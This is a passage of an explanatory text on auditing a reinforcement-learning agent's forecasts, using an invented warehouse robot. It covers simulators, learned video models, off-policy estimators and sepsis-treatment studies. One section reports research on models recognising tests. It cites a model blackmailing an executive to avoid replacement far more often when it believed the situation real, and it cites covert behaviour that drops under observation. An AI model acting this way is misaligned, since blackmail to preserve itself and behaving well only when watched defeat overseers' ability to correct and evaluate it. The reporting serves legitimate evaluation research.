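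Drift also limits how much we can learn about the alternative from the recorded episode. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in Gumbel models the recorded step has no influence on the answer if none of the states that could have followed it could also follow the changed step. Suppose the robot met a pallet in the left aisle on step 30. If in the alternative it would have been in the right aisle by then, with an entirely different set of possible next positions, the model uses the ordinary probabilities for that aisle. The calculation still produces a detailed account of what would have happened, but from that step on the account describes a typical run. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the alternatives to paths that the recorded episode still influences, which sometimes excludes the best path.

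To check a claim that the robot acted because of something it saw, the auditor should compare the robot's next action after the change, while the two runs still share a history. If the claim is that the other turn would have gone worse, the runs can diverge by any amount, as long as the auditor compares arrival rates over many replays instead of matching the runs step by step.

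## Using a simulator or a learned model in place of the world

Most of the rollouts and replays so far ran in simulators. An agent that plays Atari games or solves Sokoban puzzles acts in the simulator itself, so rollouts there measure its real chances, and the only error is the Monte Carlo error discussed earlier. The invented warehouse robot works in a real building, so rollouts in a simulated warehouse measure only how often it would arrive in time in the simulation, and the real rate may be different.

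Suppose an auditor runs the robot from 1,000 simulated starts and it arrives in time in 710 of them. The success rate of 0.71 has a standard error of only 0.014, but that doesn't account for differences between the simulated warehouse and the real one, such as a floor with better grip.

Many robots learn in a simulator before they move to a real workplace. If such a robot expects to arrive in time in 80% of runs, and does so in 80% of simulated runs but 60% of real ones, its expectation is accurate for the simulator but too high for the workplace. The auditor therefore has to specify the environment along with the other parts of the claim.

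### Why the agent's own model cannot be the judge

If an agent already contains a world model, an auditor can run the rollouts inside it. If the results match the agent's estimate, the estimate is consistent with the model. That is useful evidence about what the agent expects, but it can't show whether the expectation is accurate. Suppose the robot's model leaves out forklifts. The robot expects a 0.9 chance of arriving in time, and it arrives in time in 90% of the model's rollouts, however many forklifts there are in the real building.

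An agent's model may also be least reliable about the actions the agent rarely takes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on the game-playing system MuZero, whose model learns to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices instead of images. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they measured

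| Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ uₖ |

where both sums run over the h steps, r is the reward the environment gave and u is the reward the model predicted.

The error was close to zero over the shortest horizons but grew as the horizon lengthened to 5 or 10 steps, even for the policy that had produced the training data. The researchers then took every possible sequence of four or eight actions and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. Models were also most accurate about the policy from their own stage of training. In the two control tasks, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

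The agents could still play well because MuZero's search favours actions to which its policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate about those. When He and colleagues removed this preference from a version of the search without the value network, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that its model is right about the options it rejects. If the warehouse robot nearly always turns left, its model's predictions about turning right are particularly unreliable. The experiments covered only one type of agent in three environments without randomness, but researchers have since found a similar weakness in learned models of robots, described below.

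### Reading a plan or simulating the agent

An auditor can instead train a separate model of the environment and run the agent in it. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared this approach with reading the agent's internal state. They tried to predict the next five moves of four kinds of Sokoban agent, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five moves were right. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan with a learned world model. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

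For each agent, the researchers trained a predictor on up to 50,000 recorded steps. The predictor for MuZero got the agent's next five moves right 40% of the time when given only the board and the current move. Accuracy rose to 87% when it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most in its search. Accuracy can't be expected to reach 100%, because MuZero searches again before every move and may change its plan.

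DRC and IMPALA have no readable plan, but their hidden activity moderately improved the predictions. In 2024 it was unclear whether this activity contained a plan or was only a more convenient description of the board. Later editing experiments by Bush and colleagues on the same type of network are good evidence that DRC's activity contains a plan.

Chung and colleagues also trained a separate model of the game for DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent in it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of the other two agents, because the model was almost identical to the game. The researchers then made the game harder to model in three ways:

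- They used a much smaller model. In one example, it showed the agent pushing a box through a wall.
- They made the game ignore the agent's move 25% of the time. The model always predicts a single outcome, so it could not represent this.
- They displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position.

Predictions of the agent's actions generally lost more accuracy when they came from simulation than when they came from reading the agent's plan. A plan can be wrong about the world and still show what the agent will do next, because the agent acts on it. In simulation, the agent responds to the model's faulty images, which may be unlike anything it saw in training, so it may do things it would never do in the real game.

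The results for events were less clear. The researchers painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Plans helped, and simulation in a good model did very well. The hidden activity of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward and the agents could ignore it. An auditor who looks inside the warehouse robot for a collision that carries no penalty might find nothing for the same reason. With the poorer models, neither plans nor simulation was consistently better.

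The researchers read plans from one pair of agents and simulated the other pair, so some of the difference may come from the agents and not the methods. They had also trained MuZero's model to predict whole images, including the blue square, which an ordinary MuZero model doesn't do. The 87% is still strong evidence that this agent usually follows its plan, but it doesn't show that the agent is right about what the plan will achieve.

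### Robots in learned video models

Chung and colleagues warned that simulation might not suit agents that see the real world through a camera, because the model would have to predict everything in the image. By 2026, several groups were evaluating robots in models that do this. The model starts from real camera images. The robot's policy chooses an action, the model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. A person or another neural network then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

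Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained models to simulate robot tasks using about 600 short recordings of robot movement per task, which one person could collect in around six hours. They tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, from 20 starting positions per task, both in the model and on a real robot. Scores in the two settings were strongly correlated in all four tasks, though in three of them the policies tended to score slightly higher in the model. The starting positions were similar to those in the model's training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would handle unfamiliar ones.

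In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared policy scores from their model with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark in which real robots attempt many tasks in different places. They ran eight policies in the model, starting from RoboArena's opening images, and generated 4,186 videos. A language model scored the progress in each video from 0 to 5, so a robot could get credit for what it did before, say, the object vanished from the video. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.970, close to what we would get if the two rankings differed only by swapping two neighbouring policies. With pass-or-fail scoring, the rank correlation was 0.922.

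Other groups compared their models with a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their model 240 sequences of actions from four policies and had people judge the resulting videos. Since the actions were fixed in advance, this doesn't test how a policy would react to mistakes in the generated images. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) let the policies react, running eight versions of a policy from the same 300 starting points in both their model and LIBERO, a physics simulator for robot arms.

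| Model | Compared with | Ranking of policies | Level of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive World Simulator | Real robots | Strong correlation | Slightly too high in three of four tasks |
| RoboWorld | Real robots | Rank correlation 0.970 | A correlation doesn't measure this |
| DreamTrue | RoboTwin 2.0 simulator | Rank correlation 0.937 | Average error 7.1 points |
| PrimeSim | LIBERO simulator | Rank correlation 1.00 | Average error 2.8 points |

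PrimeSim's average error of 2.8 points is the full error for an agent that runs only in LIBERO, but for a real robot it leaves out the difference between LIBERO and the real world, which could be much larger. The comparisons with real robots are more relevant to a warehouse, but they mainly support claims about rankings. For example, RoboWorld's ordinary correlation with the real scores was 0.989, and it would be the same if the model halved every score.

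The rankings in the PrimeSim experiment were also fairly easy to get right, because the policies' success rates on LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. An auditor checking whether one robot does better after a left turn or a right turn may be looking for a difference of only a few percentage points.

### Imagined successes and underrated policies

Most recordings of robots show successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure. It may then show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. In the DreamTrue experiment, a comparison model often generated false successes like this. The best-fit line for its scores was 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate, so a policy that always failed would have scored about 9%.

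To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, and generated videos of the results. They had no real footage of the altered movements for comparison, but people could still spot impossible events, such as an object hanging in the air. The researchers trained a network on these judgements and used its scores to improve the model. In tests with altered movements, the share of videos with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

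The improved model's overall bias was only 0.42 percentage points, equivalent to one extra success in 240 runs. But its average error across the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty was 7.1 points. The model scored some combinations too high and others too low, and these errors mostly cancelled out. A small overall bias therefore doesn't make the estimate for a particular situation reliable.

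Models can also underestimate how well good policies perform. Davies and colleagues tested a publicly available video model with extra training on LIBERO. The results for the three strongest policies are below.

| Success in LIBERO | Score in the comparison model | Underrated by |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | 12.0 points |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | 12.7 points |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | 18.3 points |

The policy with the highest success rate got the lowest score of the three. The three policies differ so little in LIBERO that their true order is uncertain, but that policy was underrated by far too much for it to be chance. PrimeSim itself was never off by more than 7 points.

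Both biases appeared in an earlier model. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested a policy that had produced some of the model's training data, then added random noise to the policy's actions so that the model had to predict the results of unfamiliar movements.

| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Score in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar policy, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
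| Familiar policy, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Familiar policy, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Familiar policy, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Low noise, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| High noise, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the model preserved the order of the four sets of tasks and the order of the three noise levels. But its scores did not show how the familiar policy compared with the noisy ones. On average over the four sets of tasks, the familiar policy succeeded in 67% of LIBERO runs and scored 0.42 in the model, while the policy with low noise succeeded in 9% and scored 0.50. The scores are too uncertain to establish that the noisy policy does better in the model, but they clearly fail to reproduce a difference of more than 50 percentage points in LIBERO.

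This is a serious problem for a claim that compares two turns. If the warehouse robot usually turns left, a learned model might underrate the left turn and overrate a forced right turn. Subtracting one score from the other would then add the two biases instead of cancelling them.

A realistic video is weak evidence that a learned model has predicted the right outcome. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared long generated runs with real robot runs, and people scored each generated run from 0 to 3. Runs needed the right outcome to score 2 or 3, and video quality mainly decided which of the two they got. Two automatic measures of visual stability correlated negatively with these scores (−0.45 and −0.42). A video in which nothing moves is perfectly stable, even though it doesn't show the effects of the robot's actions.

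Measures of visual fidelity correlated better, at 0.78 on average, though this partly reflects how people assigned the scores. Ma and colleagues conclude that it matters more for a model to follow the robot's actions over a long run than to look realistic for a moment. Each of their runs had about 20 to 30 generated segments, and an error in one carries over to the next.

### Correcting simulated runs with a few real ones

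The size and direction of the bias depend on the model, the policy and the action, so an auditor has to measure it. If some real trials are possible, the auditor can run the robot from the same starts in the real warehouse and in the simulator, and use the difference to correct a much larger number of simulated runs. This is an example of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. The corrected success rate is

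S + (R − S′)

where S is the simulated success rate over many starts, and R and S′ are the real and simulated success rates over the paired starts.

In the invented example, S is 0.71 over 1,000 starts. The auditor chooses another 30 starts at random and runs the robot from each one in both the simulator and the real world. The robot arrives in time in 24 simulated runs and 21 real ones, so S′ is 0.80 and R is 0.70. The corrected rate is 0.71 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.61.

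The corrected estimate is lower than the 70% arrival rate in the real trials because the simulated robot did better on these 30 starts than on the other 1,000. This suggests that the auditor happened to pick easy starts.

How much the simulator helps depends on how often the paired runs disagree. If d is the share of pairs that disagree, n is the number of pairs and N is the number of other simulated runs, the standard error is approximately

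√([d − (R − S′)²]/n + S(1 − S)/N)

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 real trials alone | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Corrected simulation, 7 of 30 pairs disagree | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Corrected simulation, 3 of 30 pairs disagree | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The 1,000 simulated runs don't help the auditor if there are seven disagreements, but with three, the result is as precise as one from about 65 real trials. Simulators with the same average bias, like these two, can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

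The auditor can avoid doing worse than with the real trials alone by giving the simulator less weight. A later version of the method uses R + λ(S − S′), where λ = 0 ignores the simulator and λ = 1 gives the formula above. The best weight is higher when simulated and real results agree more closely. With seven disagreements, the best weight is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 0.66 with a standard error just under 0.08. Choosing the weight from the same 30 pairs adds some uncertainty.

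Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They combined a small number of paired trials, run both on the real robot and in a physics simulator, with many runs in the simulator alone. This gave similar confidence intervals with 20% to 25% fewer real trials, which is a worthwhile saving, though most were still necessary.

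The correction is valid only if the paired starts are a random sample of the situations in the claim. If the auditor tests the real robot only when the warehouse is quiet, the correction will not remove the simulator's errors about busy periods. The correction also applies to an average, so for the claim about the junction, every pair has to begin there with the relevant history, and the auditor needs separate pairs for left and right turns. Matching the starts can also be difficult, because a video model begins with the camera images, which don't show whether a forklift is waiting out of sight.

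### Agents that recognise a test

Even an accurate simulator can give the wrong answer if the agent notices that it is in one. Agents built on language models can often tell. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better when the transcripts showed an agent at work than when they showed a chat.

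Models can behave very differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. These figures alone don't prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else about the runs may have influenced both what the model said and what it did. But in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence that models are less likely to act covertly when they are aware of being tested.

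Claude Opus 5.5 showed restraint in replays of the Mythos 5 incident, but it may not do so in real work if it held back because it recognised a test. Mythos 5 did not stop despite evidence that the target was real. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent will behave better in a test, or that convincing it the situation is real will change what it does.

If the warehouse robot ran on a language model, it might recognise a simulation and take more risks because it expected nobody to get hurt, or fewer because it expected someone to be watching. Its stated chance of arriving in time could also change, so the auditor might be checking an expectation that the robot holds only during tests. Paired trials correct for this only if the real trials look like ordinary work. If an engineer clears the aisle and stands beside the robot, it may recognise that the real trial is a test too.

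To look for the problem, the auditor can present histories from the robot's ordinary work in the simulator and compare the robot's next actions with the recorded ones. The auditor can also add or remove a single clue, such as a file name containing the word "test", and compare the results with placebo replays. If the robot's behaviour changes, the simulated success rate is biased. If it doesn't, the robot may still be responding to a clue the auditor hasn't thought of.

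## Estimating outcomes from logs of a deployed agent

Logs of the robot's ordinary work avoid both problems with simulators, because they come from the real warehouse and the robot was not being tested when it made them. But they record only what followed the actions the robot took.

### What the logs show directly

If the robot saves its forecast at the junction before it turns, an auditor can check calibration without any reset. Suppose a log contains 2,000 visits on which the robot forecast a chance close to 0.8 of arriving in time and then turned left. It arrived in time on 1,440 of them, a rate of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.01. The forecasts were therefore too high by about 0.08 on average, far more than chance could explain.

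If the robot didn't save its forecasts, the auditor can recalculate them from the saved network, provided the log includes everything the network received, including its memory. The auditor also needs to know whether anyone intervened. If a supervisor clears the aisle whenever the robot reports a low forecast, those forecasts will look too pessimistic, because the logged outcomes depend on the supervisor's help as well as the robot's actions.

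The same log contains only 12 right turns. If the robot arrived in time on 8 of them, the rate is 0.67, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.39 to 0.86. That interval includes both the 0.6 the robot expects and 0.8, so the log barely tests the claim about turning right.

### Importance weights

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would do from data recorded while another was acting. The policy in question is called the target policy, π, and the one that produced the log is the behaviour policy, μ. Importance sampling gives each record a weight, which is large if the target policy would make the recorded choices more often than the behaviour policy did:

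w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, and T is the number of choices in the record. The estimate is the average of weight times return over all n records:

V̂ = (w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n) / n

Suppose that engineers had programmed the robot to turn right at random on 5% of its visits to the junction, and that its true chance of arriving after a right turn is 0.62. The target policy always turns right at the junction and then acts as the robot normally does. Each right turn has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and each left turn 0. All later ratios are 1 because the two policies are identical after the turn.

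In 2,000 visits, the auditor expects 100 right turns. Suppose the log contains 110, and the agent arrives in time after 68 of them. The estimate is 20 × 68 / 2,000 = 0.68, which is too high mainly because there are more right turns than expected. Weighted importance sampling corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives (20 × 68) / (20 × 110) = 0.62. This estimate has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, but it usually varies much less than the unweighted one.

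### A learned value model and the doubly robust combination

The auditor can instead train a model, Q̂(s, a), to predict the return after each action. The estimate is the model's average prediction for the target policy's choices, starting from each recorded state:

V̂ = average over records of Σₐ π(a|s) Q̂(s, a)

A common method for tasks with several steps is fitted Q evaluation, which trains each prediction towards the recorded reward plus the discounted prediction for the target policy's next choice. The results vary little because every record contributes, including those with left turns. But if the model learned mainly from junctions with wider aisles, it might predict 0.70 for a right turn here. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

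They combine the two methods by using the weighted records to correct the model. For a single choice, each record contributes

V̂(s) + w [G − Q̂(s, a)]

where V̂(s) is the model's prediction for the target policy. In the example, the model predicts 77 arrivals from the 110 right turns, and there were 68. The corrected estimate is 0.70 + 20 × (68 − 77)/2,000 = 0.61. An auditor uses the same idea when correcting simulated runs with a few real ones. With several choices, the correction works backwards from the end of the record:

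V(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γ V(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t.

| Method | Estimate (true value 0.62) | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.68 | 0.08 | None |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.62 | 0.05 | Small, and disappears as the log grows |
| Learned value model | 0.70 | Usually small | Whatever error the model makes, here 0.08 |
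| Doubly robust | 0.61 | 0.05 | None, if the auditor fits the model on separate records |

If the auditor knows the behaviour policy's probabilities, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased even with a poor model, and a better model only reduces the variance. If the auditor has to estimate the probabilities too, the estimate still converges on the right answer as long as either the probabilities or the model is right, which is why it is called doubly robust.

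Jiang and Li tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. It was more accurate than both forms of importance sampling for all four target policies. In a sailing task, weighted importance sampling was equally accurate for two of the four policies.

### Why long sequences use up the data

Checking a claim about one forced turn requires only one unusual choice per record. Judging a new version of the robot's network from the old version's log is much harder, because the two may differ at every step. Suppose the new version always makes the same choice in a given situation, and the old version had a 50% chance of making that choice at each of 10 steps. On average, one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches at every step. That record gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get a weight of 0.

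A log of 10,000 records contains about 10 that match. If all 10 end in success, ordinary importance sampling gives an estimated success rate of 1.02, which is impossible. With 20 steps, about one record in a million would match.

The effective sample size gives a warning of this problem:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Ten records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one record has nine times the weight of each other record, the effective sample size falls to 3.6. Weighting each reward only by the choices made before it helps when rewards arrive throughout an episode, but not when the only reward comes at the end.

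A cleverer estimator can't remove the problem in general. Jiang and Li prove that, without knowledge of how different histories are related, the variance of any unbiased estimate from one record is at least

Σ E[(ρ₁ × … × ρₜ₋₁)² Var(V(sₜ))]

where the sum runs over the steps, including the final outcome. Var(V(sₜ)) measures how much the chance of success can still change at step t, given everything up to then. In the 10-step example, the average squared weight is 1,024. If the chance of success is 0.6 and nothing before the end reveals the result, the minimum variance is 1,024 × 0.24 = 246 per record. Even the best unbiased estimate from 10,000 records therefore has a standard error of 0.16. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit if its value model is perfect.

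A value model that generalises from similar situations can also need an impractically large log, as Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assume that every policy's true action values are a weighted sum of d known features, and that the log covers all the features as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression works well for a single decision, but in some environments with H steps, any method needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as (d/2)ᴴ. For 10 features and 10 steps, (d/2)ᴴ is about 10 million.

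The theorem covers the worst case, so a particular warehouse may be easier to evaluate. Estimation can still work if the target policy is close to the recorded one, or if stronger assumptions about the features hold. An auditor who relies on such assumptions needs a reason to believe them that doesn't come from the estimate itself.

### Overlap, known probabilities and hidden causes

Overlap means that the log contains the actions being evaluated, taken in the relevant situations. If the robot always turns left at this junction, μ is zero for a right turn, so the weight is undefined and a value model can only extrapolate from other places.

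The auditor also needs the correct action probabilities. If the robot turned right on 5% of visits but the auditor thinks it was 10%, ordinary importance sampling halves the estimate. A robot's software can record the probability of each action when it chooses, whereas researchers who study human decisions have to estimate it.

Finally, the log must include everything that influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the right aisle is clear half the time and crowded the other half, and the robot's chance of arriving is 0.9 when it is clear and 0.3 when it is crowded. Its overall chance of arriving after a right turn is then 0.6. But if operators who can see the aisle send the robot right in 90% of the clear cases and 10% of the crowded ones, the robot will arrive after 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the recorded right turns. A larger log would not remove this bias, but choosing when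 to turn right at random would avoid it, as would logging everything the operators saw.

Hidden causes can distort estimates more over a sequence of decisions than over a single one. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which a hidden coin toss decides the outcome and the actions have no effect. The strength of the hidden cause is Γ, the largest factor by which it can change the odds of an action. With Γ = 4, for example, the recorded policy might choose action 1 two thirds of the time when the coin toss leads to success and one third of the time when it doesn't. After one decision, action 1 seems to succeed 67% of the time. After ten, always choosing action 1 seems to succeed 99.9% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

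If a hidden cause affects only one known decision, and the auditor can put a limit on Γ, the log can support a worst-case bound. The simplest bound divides the estimated success rate by Γ, so with Γ = 2 an estimate of 0.84 guarantees only 0.42. Namkoong and colleagues derived a tighter bound and tested it on a simulated hospital, where a hidden cause affected only the first decision about antibiotics. Their bound showed that giving antibiotics at once was better for any Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bound was conclusive only up to 1.75. The method would suit a warehouse where an operator chooses the first turn and the robot makes every later choice. The auditor can't estimate Γ from the data, however, and has to choose it from knowledge of how the operators work.

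### Sepsis treatment: the AI Clinician and its critics

In sepsis, a severe response to infection damages the organs. Clinicians repeatedly choose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained an agent on hospital records of these decisions. They reported that the agent's choices had a reliably higher estimated value, on average, than the clinicians' choices, and that mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses the agent would have chosen. But clinicians, not the agent, had treated the patients who provided this evidence.

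Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that such records may provide little evidence about a policy's outcomes. They trained their own sepsis policy, which chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had been treated as the policy would have chosen throughout their stays. Those stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

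Each estimator failed differently. Ordinary importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The value model gave the learned policy a score of about 70, when even 50 would require that nobody died, unless stays also became much shorter. A weighted estimator made it seem best never to give fluids or vasopressors, because patients who had received neither were less ill to begin with.

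Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that a policy must be good if patients do best when their doses match it. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the learned policy's, but the same was true of a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Clinicians give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever the policy recommends. Low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's is therefore weak evidence that its policy is good.

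These results don't show that the AI Clinician's choices were bad. Three of its developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the warnings. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a short version they co-wrote for a medical journal, concludes that such records are most reliable for refining existing practice. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gives more details of the system in response to a separate critique by Jeter and colleagues.

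A favourable estimate can be wrong. In Oberst and Sontag's simulated hospital, described earlier, weighted importance sampling and the learned model both gave estimates that were too optimistic, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

### Sepsis studies since 2025

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the simpler choice of whether to start one additional drug, vasopressin, in each hour. They developed a rule from the records of 3,608 patients and evaluated it mainly on 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas clinicians did so in 31%. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that the rule's reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The odds of death were 19% lower when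 care matched the rule.

The interval doesn't cover bias from hidden causes, so Kalimouttou and colleagues ran separate checks. In one, they repeated the analysis using whether a death fell in an odd or even time block as the outcome, which the drug shouldn't affect. They also calculated E-values, which measure how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a result. The clinicians' guide *ABC’S of AI* uses 1.46 as an example in its commentary on the study. The usual formula gives the same figure for a 19% reduction in the odds of a common outcome. A hidden cause linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could therefore account for the whole association, and an unrecorded difference in how ill patients were might be that strong.

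Other researchers have tried to design policies that overlap enough with the logged decisions from the start. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds policies from the treatments that clinicians use most often in each situation. For sepsis, allowing the three most common treatments instead of one increased the effective sample size tenfold. It also moved the policy closer to current practice, so the estimate became more reliable partly because it was for a less ambitious policy.

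Small effective samples remain common. *Smart Imitator* reports an estimated mortality of about 12% for its two sepsis policies, compared with 21% for clinicians. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examines a similar problem in stroke treatment, where the largest weight on a single patient was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

| Policy | Size of the full sample | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy, sepsis | 3,855 | 25 |
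| Clinicians' most common choices, sepsis | 3,855 | 167 |
| *Smart Imitator*'s two policies, sepsis | 37,915 | 733 and 860 |
| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, stroke | 44,894 | 94 |

The way researchers prepare a log can also hide a policy's faults. Many studies divide hospital records into equal time steps, although clinicians make decisions at irregular intervals. In a simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that policies trained on such records adapted poorly to irregular timing. Evaluation on records divided in the same way could not detect this weakness. An auditor could miss a similar weakness in a warehouse robot if the log stores one observation per second but the robot makes several decisions each second.

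### When the agent and the auditor use the same estimator

An agent's value estimate may come from nearly the same calculation as the auditor's. Wang, Foster and Kakade note that deep Q-networks, the DQN agents mentioned earlier, can be seen as a neural-network version of fitted Q-iteration. That method is closely related to fitted Q evaluation, but it estimates the value of choosing the best available action instead of following a fixed policy. If an auditor uses fitted Q evaluation on the log that trained the robot, both estimates may be too high for right turns for the same reason, such as a faulty arrival sensor or too few records from busy periods. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the robot's expectation is accurate. Disagreement is more informative, although it doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

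Some studies support a policy with its expected return. For example, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* reports higher expected returns for its learned policy in two databases, with 3,070 patients for training and testing and 372 for external validation. New patients are a better test than the training records, but the expected return is still an estimate of what would have happened if the policy had chosen their treatment.

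*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) separates the two calculations more carefully. For each policy, it averages predictions from three evaluation models trained separately from the critic that helped choose the treatments. It estimates the clinicians' treatment probabilities without using the test outcomes, and raises very small ones to 0.0001 so that no single choice can receive an enormous weight, which limits the variance but adds some bias.

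Separate models can share an error if they learn from the same records. For the warehouse robot, an auditor could get more independent evidence by setting aside logs that the robot never trained on, and by using importance weights from recorded random turns instead of a second value network. If the arrival sensor is faulty, the auditor also needs another record of the outcome, such as the loading bay's camera.

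## What cannot be established when the world cannot be reset

A log covers only the route the robot took, and in a working warehouse nobody can put the forklifts, the staff and the robot back as they were to try another one. This mainly limits checks of whether the robot's expectations were accurate. If engineers saved the robot's network and memory, an auditor can still load them years later, read the expectation and test whether the robot acts on it.

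### One forecast about one unrepeated situation

The invented robot forecasts a 0.8 chance of arriving in time, turns left and is late. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 1. Being late is weak evidence against a forecast of 0.8, because a robot with a true chance of 0.8 is late one time in five. An auditor who had thought true chances of 0.8 and 0.5 equally likely should now favour 0.5 by odds of 5 to 2.

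Measuring the true chance takes repeated runs from the same state, and even measuring the average error over many states takes two runs from each. No number of records from other visits can replace these runs, because visits that look identical in the log may have had different true chances. The auditor could tell such visits apart only by recording something new, such as how many forklifts were running.

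The best substitute for repeating a visit exactly is a set of visits that match it on everything the auditor thinks matters. Matching on more factors leaves fewer visits. If 400 visits match on load and time of day, their arrival rate has a standard error of about 0.02. If only 25 of those also match on forklift traffic, the standard error rises to 0.08, but the result is more likely to apply to the original visit.

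In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score forecasts of events that happen only once, such as the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day falling between 84 and 85°F. Agents built on language models search the web and give a probability. The system stores it and scores it about a day later, once the outcome is known. Three models trained on these scores for eight days, with 500 questions a day, and their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. These measures cover groups of questions, so they don't show whether any single forecast, such as the one for Dallas, was right. The agents also had no influence over the weather, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent forecasts its own success.

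### The same episode with the other action

Once an agent has turned left, nobody can observe what would have happened in that episode if it had turned right. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). In an example from *Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives four more years. She would have died after one year if she had had a new operation instead, but her doctors can never learn this.

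More data can't solve the problem, as the example of the two hidden coins showed. It can only narrow the range of possible answers.

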